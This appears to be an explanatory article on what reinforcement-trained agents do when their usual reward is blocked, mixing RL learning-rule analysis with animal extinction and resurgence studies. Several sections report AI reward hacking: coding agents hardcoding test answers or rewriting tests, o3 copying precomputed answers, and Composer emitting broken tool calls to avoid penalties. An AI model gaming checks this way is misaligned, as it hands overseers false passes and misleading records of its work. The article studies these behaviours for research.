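# How reinforcement-trained agents behave when their usual source of reward is blocked

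## What does it mean for an agent's reward to be blocked?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high reward become more likely in similar situations and those followed by low reward become less likely. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing, given as a probability for each available action. The agent is not told which action is correct and has to try actions to find out what reward they bring, so its behavior depends heavily on what has been rewarded so far.

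An agent's reward is blocked when a behaviour that used to be rewarded no longer is, or when the agent can no longer carry it out. The behaviour may then decline, which psychologists call extinction. It may continue anyway (persistence), or the agent may replace it with another behaviour that is rewarded (substitution).

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a video game that human players understand as a boat race to the finish. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributes this behavior to the points for targets,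 which made circling the best policy under the score as written, so the fault was in the score rather than the agent's learning.

Suppose the designers remove those three targets. The boat could keep circling the empty lagoon, gradually stop circling, or find another cluster of targets. The likely outcome depends on exactly what the designers changed and whether the agent is still in training.

### Training a language model on code and mathematics

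A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Its weights, usually billions of adjustable numbers, determine how probable each next piece is given the text so far. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of existing text. Many then train it further with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the procedure in detail. At each training step the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of 512 rollouts (complete attempts at a task by a model in training). A rule compared each mathematical answer with the known one, and a compiler ran submitted code against prepared test cases. The algorithm then calculated each attempt's advantage by subtracting the average score of the 16 attempts at the same question from that attempt's score and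 scaling the result. Training made attempts that scored above the average more probable and those below it less probable. Over 10,400 steps, or roughly 5.3 million attempts, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek had skipped the usual earlier stage of training the model to imitate worked solutions, so most of the change in its behavior came from the reward.

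The algorithm uses only the score, however, and an agent can earn a score in more than one way. For example, a coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands) might be given a folder containing a problem statement, a file for the solution, a list of test cases and a script that runs the tests. It receives reward when the script reports a pass. The agent can get that pass by solving the problem, by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem, or by rewriting the tests so that any program passes. This setup is close to the one in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which gave commercial coding agents these four files to measure how often they cheat.

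A reward channel is any way an agent's behaviour can bring it reward. Solving the problem is the way the designers intended. Recognising the inputs and rewriting the tests are exploits, and getting reward through an exploit is reward hacking, which some researchers call specification gaming.

Tasks can also contain exploits that nobody added on purpose. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public collections of coding tasks for reinforcement learning, in which 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. The same wrong program passes the same weak tests on every rollout, so this error does not average out as random noise would.

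### Five kinds of block

A source of reward is blocked when it no longer produces reward, when the agent cannot use it, or when it produces reward too rarely for the agent to learn from it. Designers, supervisors and the difficulty of a task can each block different sources of reward for the coding agent.

| Kind of block | What changes for the coding agent | Which routes close |
|---|---|---|
| Reward withdrawn | Every attempt scores zero, whatever the tests report | All three |
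| Exploit closed or penalised | The test files become read-only, or a judge gives detected cheating a zero | Rewriting the tests; recognising the inputs too, if the tests are hidden or the judge catches it |
| Intended route impossible or too hard | A test demands a wrong answer, or the problem exceeds the agent's ability | Solving the problem |
| Reward given but not observed | The tests run, but the score never reaches the training algorithm | None as a source of reward; all three as a source of learning |
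| Actions overridden | A supervising program replaces certain commands before they run | Whichever route needs those commands, for instance rewriting the tests |

When reward is withdrawn, the tests still run and the code still works, but honest work and cheating now both receive zero reward. The reward therefore gives the agent no basis for replacing one with the other. Whether the old behaviour fades at all depends on the update rule.

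**Exploit closed or penalised.** Closing an exploit is more selective, and developers can easily close less than they intended. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) compared several levels of access to the tests. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from rewriting them, but agents could still pass by writing code that recognised the test inputs. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but also lowered performance on ordinary tasks. A developer can instead add tests. The hardened condition in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* scores each task on roughly a hundred generated tests, compared with three in the original collection.

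A penalty, by contrast, lets the exploit run but withholds the reward it would have earned. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run that used both measures. The developers ran each submitted patch in a separate environment, so that changes to the agent's own workspace could not reach the tests. They also had a second model examine the submissions that passed, and gave zero reward to those it classified as hacks. Exploits that the second model misses still earn full reward, so this kind of penalty may block an obvious version of an exploit but not a subtler one.

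**Intended route impossible or too hard.** Zhong and colleagues deliberately made honest success impossible by changing tests to contradict the written specification, for example by requiring the answer 3 where the specification implies 2. Tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass are impossible tasks, and both exploits remain available on them. Gabor and colleagues accidentally included nine problems with a similar flaw, where the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's Codex hardcoded test answers on 0.7% of the 145 ordinary problems and 44.4% of those nine. That is only four of nine problems, so it is weak evidence for the size of the increase, but the rates for the agents from Anthropic and Google also rose (from 2.1% to 33.3% and from 0% to 22.2%).

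Reward can be blocked even when a problem is solvable. If an agent solves it once in ten thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts will almost never contain a success to reinforce. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied two small models that had permission to edit their tests. The models tried to cheat, failed, and shifted to solving the problems honestly. They earned too little reward that way on medium and hard problems, and went back to rewriting the tests. Difficulty also affects hacking after training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), the rate of hacking rose steadily as the task got harder across most of the five released models and the games.

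**Reward given but not observed.** This differs from withdrawal, where the agent observes a reward of zero and can learn from it. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) models unobserved reward with a monitor between the agent and its reward. At step $t$ the environment produces a reward $r_t$. If the monitor is truthful, the agent observes either $r_t$ or the symbol $\bot$, for "unobservable". The agent's objective still counts every reward, seen or unseen, as well as any penalty for observing.

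Parisi and colleagues give the example of a corridor with a small coin near the agent at the left end, a large coin far away at the right end, and a button with a penalty for pressing it. The agent sees a coin's reward only if it has pressed the button. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pressing the button. But an agent that starts with equally high estimates for everything and lowers them only on evidence walks to the small coin because it is nearer, and keeps doing so because no observation corrects its estimate. They distinguish this problem from sparse reward, where most rewards are zero but the agent sees all of them. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends this work to rewards that may never become observable.

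Missing scores also caused trouble in the training of Composer, a commercial coding agent made by Cursor, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The developers initially discarded every example with an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded attempt could never bring a negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

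**Actions overridden.** The agent chooses one action and the environment carries out another. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) write $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ for the probability that action $a$ is executed in situation $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this probability is $\pi(a \mid s)$. One of their examples is a constraint that removes forbidden actions and scales up the probabilities of the remaining ones in proportion.

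This kind of block deserves its own category because it can change what an agent does without changing its policy. Suppose the coding agent solves the problem in 20% of attempts, recognises the inputs in 30% and rewrites the tests in 50%. If a supervisor forbids rewriting and rescales the rest, the rates become 40%, 60% and 0%. Someone who saw input recognition double in the logs might conclude that the agent had found a substitute, even though its policy is the same. How the override affects a learning agent over time depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms learn as though it were absent, and others learn to get around it.

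### Learning agents and fixed-weight models

When reward is blocked during training, the agent's attempts score lower, the algorithm adjusts the weights, and the next attempts differ. Extinction by weight change requires these updates. Without them, the old behaviour remains exactly as likely in the same situation, even after repeated failures.

To learn a substitute action during training, the agent must also sometimes try it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports an experiment on whether agents switch to another action after a failure. When the researchers made switching rare in the text the models first learned from, reinforcement learning made it rarer still. If a coding agent's other routes to reward are blocked, it might learn to edit its tests if it already does so occasionally, but it will not if it never does.

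Developers have stopped training most of the language models in everyday use, so repeated failure does not change those models' weights. Cursor's Composer is an exception. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor turns users' responses into reward and releases updated weights as often as every five hours.

When a fixed-weight model's usual route fails, what it does next depends on how its past training generalises to that situation and on its context, meaning the text in front of it, such as instructions, files and error messages. Context can have a large effect. On one set of impossible tasks, Zhong and colleagues measured a cheating rate of 92% for GPT-5 under a loosely worded prompt and 1% under a prompt that told it to stop and explain when a test contradicted the specification. The weights were the same, and both prompts forbade the model to modify the tests.

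In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the researchers added a sentence to the prompt during training, and both models exploited a loophole at rates near 100%. When the sentence was absent at test time, the hacking almost vanished. The models had learned to use the exploit when that sentence appears, so one would expect the hacking to return with it. This differs from extinction because the models had not been trained against the exploit.

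Removing an exploit can also lead a fixed-weight model to do a task honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a large log file, which takes about eight tool calls. Instead, o3 found the precomputed answers in a metadata folder and copied them in two calls. When the folder was removed, o3 did the task honestly. This substitution required no learning because the model could already do the task. Across the benchmark, changes to the environment cut exploit rates by 87.7% in relative terms without reducing task success.

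Such a model can change its behavior within a single task, since every failed test adds text to its context. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions, with feedback on the failures, raised the average cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. This adaptation normally ends with the task, but it can last longer if the agent keeps notes, because the stored text carries the change into later tasks, as a weight update does in training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, models with a memory that persisted across games tended to keep hacking once they had started.

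### What "preferred" means

An agent's preferred channel is the route it currently takes most often. If the coding agent rewrites the tests in 60 out of 100 attempts, then rewriting the tests is its preferred channel, whether or not it likes doing so or has any idea of reward. The frequency depends on the situation as well as the agent, as GPT-5's 92% and 1% show.

The channel an agent prefers also doesn't have to be the one that earns reward. The models that Wu and Tang trained tried to rewrite their tests in a large fraction of attempts from the first step, when most of those attempts failed. Inferring a motive from behaviour is even riskier. Gabor and colleagues found that Google's Gemini deleted the test script in a handful of runs, all with correct solutions. They attributed the deletions, which look like tampering, to a trained habit of cleaning up its own test files. Counting how often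 agents take a route cannot show whether some of them act on a belief about what earns reward.

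## What do learning rules predict when reward stops?

If an agent is still learning when its preferred route stops producing reward, its learning rule determines how much its behaviour changes. Some rules make the old behaviour less likely each time a reward is missing. Others, including the one DeepSeek used to train R1, respond only to differences in reward between attempts, so they leave the behaviour unchanged when no attempt is rewarded.

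### Learning the value of an action

The simplest learning rules store a number $Q$ for each action, which estimates the reward that action brings. After each try, the agent moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward $r$ it received:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves, and the difference $r - Q$ is the prediction error. Suppose an action has always given a reward of 1, so that $Q = 1$, and let $\alpha = 0.1$. If reward stops, the first unrewarded try produces an error of −1 and lowers the estimate to 0.9. The second produces an error of −0.9 and lowers it to 0.81. After $n$ unrewarded tries the estimate is $0.9^n$, which is 0.35 after 10 tries and below 0.1 after 22.

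The agent needs a rule for turning its estimates into choices. A common one is the softmax rule, which gives action $a$ a probability proportional to $\exp(Q_a/\tau)$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the agent favours the higher estimate. If the temperature is 0.2 and the agent has one alternative, which it values at a steady 0.3, it takes the old action 97% of the time at first, 56% of the time after ten unrewarded tries and 27% after 22. The rate never falls below 18%, because the softmax rule always leaves some probability on the worse action. If the alternative were also worth nothing, the old action would settle at 50%, because extinction would remove its lead without making it worse than the alternative.

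The counts above include only tries of the old action. The agent updates only the estimate for the action it took, so learning about the old action slows as the agent takes it less often. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate stops learning about the old action once it switches to the alternative. This happens after the twelfth unrewarded try, which lowers the old action's estimate to 0.28, just below the alternative's 0.3. If the reward then came back, the agent would not find out. If the alternative's estimate later fell below 0.28, the agent would return to the old action with no new evidence in its favour.

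This rule also gets some animal behaviour wrong. A response rewarded only occasionally starts from a lower estimate, so the rule predicts that animals will abandon it sooner than one rewarded every time, but they often keep it up for longer.

### When every attempt in a group scores zero

Policy-gradient methods need no stored value for each action. They adjust the policy's weights directly, in proportion to each attempt's advantage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the version that DeepSeek later used for R1, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. Its advantage is the group comparison described earlier, scaled by the spread of the scores:

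$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts in the group and std is the standard deviation. With pass-or-fail scores, the formula gives each success an advantage of $\sqrt{\text{failures}/\text{successes}}$ (*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, 2026). A single success among 16 attempts therefore gets 3.87, while each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. With eight successes, each success gets 1 and each failure gets −1. The advantages in a group always sum to zero.

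Suppose all 16 attempts score zero. Every numerator is then zero, and so is the standard deviation, which leaves zero divided by zero. Standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, according to *SCOPE-RL* (2026). Others add a small constant to the denominator, which also makes the advantage zero. Either way, the reward contributes nothing to the update. Scoring every attempt −1 wouldn't help, because subtracting the mean removes any amount that all the attempts share.

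So under GRPO, withdrawing all reward does not by itself cause extinction. A coding agent that rewrites its tests in 90% of attempts would keep doing so. The exploit declines if the developers block only that exploit and honest work still sometimes earns reward, because the honest attempts then score higher than the others in their group. For example, if 14 attempts in a group try to rewrite the tests and fail, while two solve the problem and pass, the two honest attempts each get an advantage of 2.65 and the others each get −0.38.

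Real training runs do stall in this way. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes one whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps, because the task was far beyond the model and all attempts within each group received the same reward. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested the problem more systematically. They asked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. They trained it for up to 1,000 iterations with a variant of GRPO and with three methods proposed for sparse or difficult rewards. All four ended with a success rate of zero. Two of the three proposed methods score each step by how much it raises the chance of eventual success, but if no continuation ever succeeds, there is no change to measure.

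In both cases, the model had never succeeded at the task, so the results show that the update does nothing, but not that a previously rewarded habit survives. The formula does imply that the habit survives if nothing else in training changes the weights, though usually something does. A training batch contains many questions that all adjust the same weights, so progress on one can change behaviour on another. Prakash and Buvanesh used this effect by mixing in smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes, and the model eventually solved the large ones too. Graphs with only two branches did not help with ten-branch graphs, because the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer.

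Some systems drop a question when the attempts at it are all right or all wrong. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that keeps sampling until every question in the batch has both right and wrong attempts. If the developers withdrew reward from every question, such a system would never fill its next batch.

### Baselines that carry over from earlier reward

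GRPO compares an attempt only with its own group, so it keeps no record of what the agent used to earn. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network alongside the policy. This network, the critic, estimates the reward still to come from each situation. The error at each step is

$$\delta = R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $R$ is the reward received, $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ are the critic's estimates before and after the step, and $\gamma$ discounts later reward. If the critic has learned an estimate of 0.9 and the attempt ends with nothing, the error is −0.9. The update makes that attempt less probable even though every other attempt failed as well. The critic is also learning, so its estimate declines much as $Q$ did, and the errors fade with it.

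In a one-step task, a critic mostly does not restore extinction. Suppose the agent takes route A 90% of the time and gets the same error of −0.9 whichever route it takes. Each attempt at A lowers the agent's preference for A over the alternative by an amount proportional to 0.1, the alternative's probability. Each attempt at the alternative raises that preference by an amount proportional to 0.9, A's probability. Because the agent takes A nine times as often, the two effects cancel on average, though the policy can still drift by chance in a single run.

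When errors differ between steps, the update favours some actions over others. Suppose an agent in a task with several steps moves from a situation to which the critic assigns a value of 0.5 to one with a value of 0.9. With no discounting, the error for that step is +0.4, even though the reward at the end never comes. Only the last step, where the reward is missing, has an error of −0.9. An algorithm that uses these one-step errors therefore keeps strengthening the opening moves of the old behaviour until the critic's estimates fall.

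*Action Guidance* (2020), a study of agents learning a strategy game, suggests that updating on unrewarded attempts can do harm. Its main agent sometimes failed to learn a useful policy and settled too early on a narrow set of actions. The study hypothesizes that the large number of these updates was the cause. The remedy was to skip them, which leaves the policy unchanged when no attempt earns a reward, as GRPO does by design.

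GRPO can also draw on results from earlier in training. *BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) combines the group's statistics with a running average over similar questions the model attempted before. Suppose those past attempts averaged 0.8 with a variance of 0.16, and the method weights past and present equally. A group of 16 failures then has a baseline of 0.4 and a scale of 0.28, so every attempt receives an advantage of about −1.4, where plain GRPO would give it zero. Chang and colleagues designed the method for early training, when a model fails at nearly everything, but the arithmetic would be the same after reward had stopped.

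Strongly discouraging failures when there are no successes to reinforce can also wreck the output. One of the methods that Prakash and Buvanesh tested weights failures heavily when the model almost always fails. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak, this method made the model lose its old behaviour and repeat the same characters over and over, and success stayed at zero.

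### The KL penalty and the entropy bonus

The training objective often includes two other terms that still affect the model when the reward term is zero. The first is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that subtracts this penalty, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.04, from the advantage term. *EchoRL* (2026) shows that the whole advantage term vanishes when scores are equal, leaving only the penalty.

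The penalty pulls the agent back towards its starting model. If that model rarely rewrote tests, rewriting will decline, and in a log of the agent's behaviour this would look just like extinction. But the honest skills that training had added would decline too, since the penalty applies to good and bad changes alike. In the experiment by Prakash and Buvanesh, a penalty that started at 0.1 and fell to 0.001 kept the text from degenerating but did not improve success.

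How much this matters depends on the setup. DAPO omits the penalty because a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it began. *DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterative variant that periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy, so the penalty then also preserves any exploit the agent learned before the replacement.

The second term is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability more evenly. For a one-state problem, *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) gives the update as

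$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi(a)^{\,1-\tau\eta}\,\exp(\eta\, r_a)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\tau$ is now the strength of the bonus. With all rewards at zero, only the power of $\pi$ remains. If $\tau\eta = 0.1$, the logarithm of the ratio between any two routes shrinks by a tenth at each update, the same decay as $Q$ in the first example. A route that was 899 times as common as another is about 11 times as common after ten updates and twice as common after 22. Eventually all routes are equally likely, whatever their merits.

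In practice, the more useful effect is that the agent keeps trying different things. In the DAPO experiments, the policy's entropy dropped quickly without such a measure, until the responses in some groups were nearly identical. Nearly identical attempts tend to get the same score, so an agent that has settled on one route is also likely to stop receiving the differences in score that GRPO needs.

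### An illustration with three routes

To see how one behaviour replaces another, it helps to take a problem small enough to solve exactly. The example below uses natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than its weights. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) writes the update as

$$\pi_{k+1}(a) \propto \pi_k(a)\,\exp(\eta\, Q(a))$$

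where $Q(a)$ is the expected return from action $a$. In a problem with a single situation and fixed rewards, $Q(a)$ is simply the average reward $r_a$. Each update multiplies the probability of a route by the same factor, so after $k$ updates the exponents add up. Writing $t = \eta k$ for training time gives

$$\pi_t(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r_a t}}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{r_b t}}$$

For very small steps this becomes the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, which Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, take as the starting point for a learning algorithm:

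$$\frac{d\pi(a)}{dt} = \pi(a)\,\big[r_a - \bar r\,\big]$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward under the current policy. A route that gives zero reward loses probability only because other routes raise the average above zero. If every route gives zero reward, then $\bar r = 0$ and the probabilities don't change, as in GRPO.

Suppose a coding agent uses route A in 89.9% of attempts, solves the problem honestly in 10% and uses a rare exploit in 0.1%. At $t = 0$ route A stops yielding reward. The honest route yields an average reward of 0.7, since the agent sometimes gets the problem wrong, and the exploit always yields 1. These numbers are invented for illustration. The example assumes that the three routes share no weights, the agent learns from exact average rewards without sampling noise, the rewards stay fixed, and there is no KL penalty or entropy bonus.

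| Training time $t$ | Route A (pays 0) | Honest route (pays 0.7) | Rare exploit (pays 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.07 |
| 5 | 20.6% | 76.0% | 3.4% | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 82.7% | 16.6% | 0.75 |
| 15 | below 0.1% | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.84 |
| 20 | below 0.1% | 19.9% | 80.1% | 0.94 |

The honest route overtakes route A at about $t = 3.1$ and leads until about $t = 15.4$, when the exploit overtakes it. A developer who stopped the run at $t = 10$ would have a mostly honest agent and might think that closing route A had solved the problem. The developer could not detect the mistake from the average reward, because it rises the whole time.

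If the honest route's reward is only 0.3, it never becomes the most common choice. It peaks at about 32% of attempts, and the exploit overtakes route A at $t = 6.8$. The honest route needs a reward of at least about 0.33 to lead at any point. This agrees in direction with Wu and Tang's result, in which models went back to rewriting tests when honest solutions received too little reward.

One can read the timing off a formula. If route $c$ pays more than route $b$ but starts out rarer, it catches up at

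$$t = \frac{\ln\big(\pi_0(b)/\pi_0(c)\big)}{r_c - r_b}$$

The time the exploit takes to overtake the honest route depends only logarithmically on its starting frequency. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, at one attempt in a million, it would overtake at $t = 38.4$ instead of 15.4. Halving its reward advantage from 0.3 to 0.15, at the original starting frequency, would delay this to $t = 30.7$. Rarity can therefore delay the exploit, but it does not change which route eventually dominates unless the starting frequency is exactly zero. Multiplying zero leaves it at zero, and *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that the update preserves the set of actions with positive probability.

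A KL penalty can change which action ends up most common. If it pulls the policy towards the starting frequencies in the table, the policy settles at probabilities proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{r_a/\beta}$. The exploit then becomes more common than honest work only if $\beta$ is below about 0.065. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the exploit would be about 18 times as common as honest work. An entropy bonus instead removes the influence of the starting frequencies. With $\tau = 0.1$, the exploit would settle at 95%.

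### What the illustration leaves out

Ordinary policy gradient is slower to take up rare actions because, as Hennes and colleagues show, it scales the update for each action by that action's current probability. At the start of the example, that would slow the rise of the exploit by a factor of 1,000 and that of the honest route by a factor of 10. In a run of ordinary length, the honest route might well remain more likely than the exploit.

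They demonstrate the problem with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails from then on. An agent trained with ordinary policy gradient learns to play heads and is then slow to switch. When they added a third action that always loses, the reward the agent lost through slow switching grew in proportion to the length of the game. For Hedge, an algorithm equivalent to the update in the illustration, the lost reward stayed constant. This setup closely resembles a blocked route to reward, except that the agent observes what reward every action would have earned, which a language model in training does not.

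A real agent learns only from the attempts it makes. At 0.1% per attempt, the exploit appears in about 1.6% of groups of 16, but if it is the only success in its group, it receives the advantage of 3.87 calculated earlier. A single run would therefore show long stretches without the exploit, followed by sudden jumps in its probability. PPO and GRPO restrain these jumps through clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can move a probability. In an example from *DAPO*, the usual setting lets a piece of text with a probability of 0.01 rise only to 0.012, while a piece already at 0.9 is effectively unlimited. *DAPO* raises the upper limit for this reason, which helps rare correct reasoning and presumably rare exploits as well.

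The assumption about separate weights is probably the least realistic. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study the case where the checker gives honest and exploiting attempts exactly the same reward. In the illustration, equal pay would leave the ratio between them fixed forever. Moya and colleagues show that under ordinary gradient training the exploit's share of rewarded attempts, $q$, grows whenever

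$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

Each $\bar s$ is the direction in weight space that makes one kind of attempt more likely: $H$ for exploits, $G$ for correct solutions and $N$ for attempts that fail the check. The first term, called leakage, is positive when weight changes that favour correct solutions over failed attempts also favour exploits over correct solutions. Positive leakage can make an exploit spread even if it earns no more reward than correct solutions and starts out rarer. The second term is never negative and grows with the exploit's share, so it favours an exploit that is already common.

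For three routes with separate weights, the condition reduces to $q > 1/2$. When two routes earn equal reward, the one the agent already takes more often increases its lead over the other. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for a policy that mixes any number of fixed behaviours.

Barzdukas and colleagues also checked whether this picture of shifting weights between existing behaviours can describe a real language model. They first trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused the same questions labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on the A questions alone, the model nearly always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on the A questions and fell from 40% to zero on the B questions.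 Training had changed which behaviour the model expressed, not made it forget the answers, since the questions were identical. The researchers had deliberately trained in both behaviours, so the experiment shows that such re-weighting can happen in a language model but gives little evidence of how often it does.

### What decides the outcome

How a blocked agent changes in training depends first on whether its attempts still differ in score. If all its attempts at a question score the same, GRPO gets no direction from the reward, and any change comes from the KL penalty, the entropy bonus or the other questions in the batch. When scores vary, the agent can learn substitutes for the blocked source of reward, but only those it tries during exploration.

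Among the routes an agent tries, relative reward has the most lasting effect. In the illustration, cutting the exploit's reward from 1 to 0.6 would make the agent settle permanently on honest work, however common the exploit had been. Making the exploit rarer only delays the switch to it. That may still be worth doing if training ends before the exploit catches up, but ordinary policy gradient, clipping and shared weights all make it hard for a developer to predict when that will happen.

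## Why does behaviour persist, or return, after its reward has stopped?

Under the learning rules described so far, a behaviour that stops bringing reward becomes steadily less likely or stays as it was. Animals and people often don't follow this pattern. They may respond faster when the reward first stops, and a behaviour that seemed to be gone may return after a break, in another place, or when its replacement stops working. The main explanations give the agent something besides a value for each action, such as a belief about which situation it is in, or a habit that changes more slowly than the rest of its behaviour.

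### When reward first stops

An extinction burst is a brief rise in a behaviour just after its reward stops. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* (Briggs, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) cites clinical reviews that found bursts of self-injury in 43% of cases where withholding its reward was the only treatment. Bursts were less than half as common when therapists also used other measures, such as rewarding a different behaviour.

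In *The Effects of Quality of Reinforcement on the Resurgence of Responding*, Romani (2025) studied three children with developmental disabilities who pressed buttons on a tablet to earn 20 seconds with a favourite activity. One of them, a 14-year-old boy, pressed a button 22.4 times a minute while it earned him videos, and an average of 60.7 times a minute in the sessions after it stopped earning them. Romani paused the clock while the boy watched the videos, so the increase did not come from having more time to press. The second child's rate also rose, from 4.1 to 7.6 presses a minute, but the third child's fell from 11.8 to 7.2.

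A value-learning rule cannot produce a burst by itself, because a missing reward can only lower its estimate of an action's value. *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (Spisak, Tcaci Popescu et al., 2025) proposes a mechanism based on prediction instead. It models infants who have one limb tied to a mobile above the crib and learn to move that limb more than the others. When an experimenter disconnects the mobile, infants sometimes briefly move the limb even more, though studies do not find this consistently.

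The model is a small neural network that predicts the effect of each movement. A wrong prediction raises a stored score for that movement, and the network tries to carry out the movement with the highest score. Disconnecting the mobile makes the predictions wrong, which can cause a short burst of extra movement until the predictions improve. The model has no external reward, so it shows how a failed prediction could cause a burst, but not that losing a reward does the same.

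Animals may also try something new when reward stops. In *Emergence of complex dynamics of choice due to repeated exposures to extinction learning*, Donoso, Packheiser and colleagues (2021) trained eight pigeons to peck a left or a right key depending on which picture they saw. Each session introduced two new pictures. Once a bird had learned both, the light in its box changed colour, and pecks in response to one of the pictures no longer brought food or any other feedback. In the first session, about three quarters of the birds pecked the other key for that picture more often than chance would predict, compared with 32% in later sessions. They usually did this in unbroken runs of 5 to 25 trials.

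Choosing the other key had never earned food for that picture, and it still did not. It did earn food for other pictures, but the birds' choices on those changed too little for a general preference for that key to explain the switch.

The birds also got faster at changing their behaviour. In the first session, every bird kept to the learned key for a while. Across all sessions, 39% showed a change within the first five trials, apparently because the birds reacted to the new light.

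### Behaviour that comes back

Spontaneous recovery is the return of an extinguished behaviour after time away. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which students played a video game and clicked to shoot enemy vehicles. They clicked more than 100 times a minute while shots destroyed vehicles and fewer than 20 after extinction. When they came back 48 hours later, they clicked more than 40 times a minute, although shooting still had no effect.

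A change of surroundings can bring back extinguished behaviour, an effect called renewal. At the end of each session, Donoso and colleagues restored the original light in the pigeons' box but still gave no food for the extinguished picture. The birds returned to the learned key more often than late in extinction, and the difference was statistically significant in 14 of 18 blocks of sessions. Renewal weakened with more sessions.

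Researchers usually test resurgence in three phases:

1. They reward a target behaviour.
2. They stop rewarding it and reward an alternative.
3. They reward neither.

If the target behaviour increases in the third phase, it has resurged. In another experiment that Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues describe, adults pressed a button for points worth money. They pressed it more than 100 times a minute in the first phase, not at all by the end of the second, and about 40 times a minute in the third.

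In Romani's study, a 14-year-old boy pressed the first button 14.3 times a minute while it earned him videos. His rate on that button fell to 0.24 when only the second button earned videos, then rose to 42.2 when neither did. With a less preferred reward, his rate hardly changed between the last two phases (4.9 and 5.0). Romani reports greater resurgence with the preferred reward in all three children, but the third child's average fell slightly between those phases, from 8.2 to 7.1.

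A break and the loss of the alternative reward can also bring back more of the old behaviour together than either does alone. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues had 80 students defend a coast from enemy planes by clicking one key, then stopped rewarding that key and rewarded another. Over four test trials, students clicked the old key more if they had waited 48 hours or if the new key had stopped working. When both had happened, the increase was roughly the sum of the two separate effects. On the first test trial, only the students who had experienced both changes clearly differed from those who had experienced neither.

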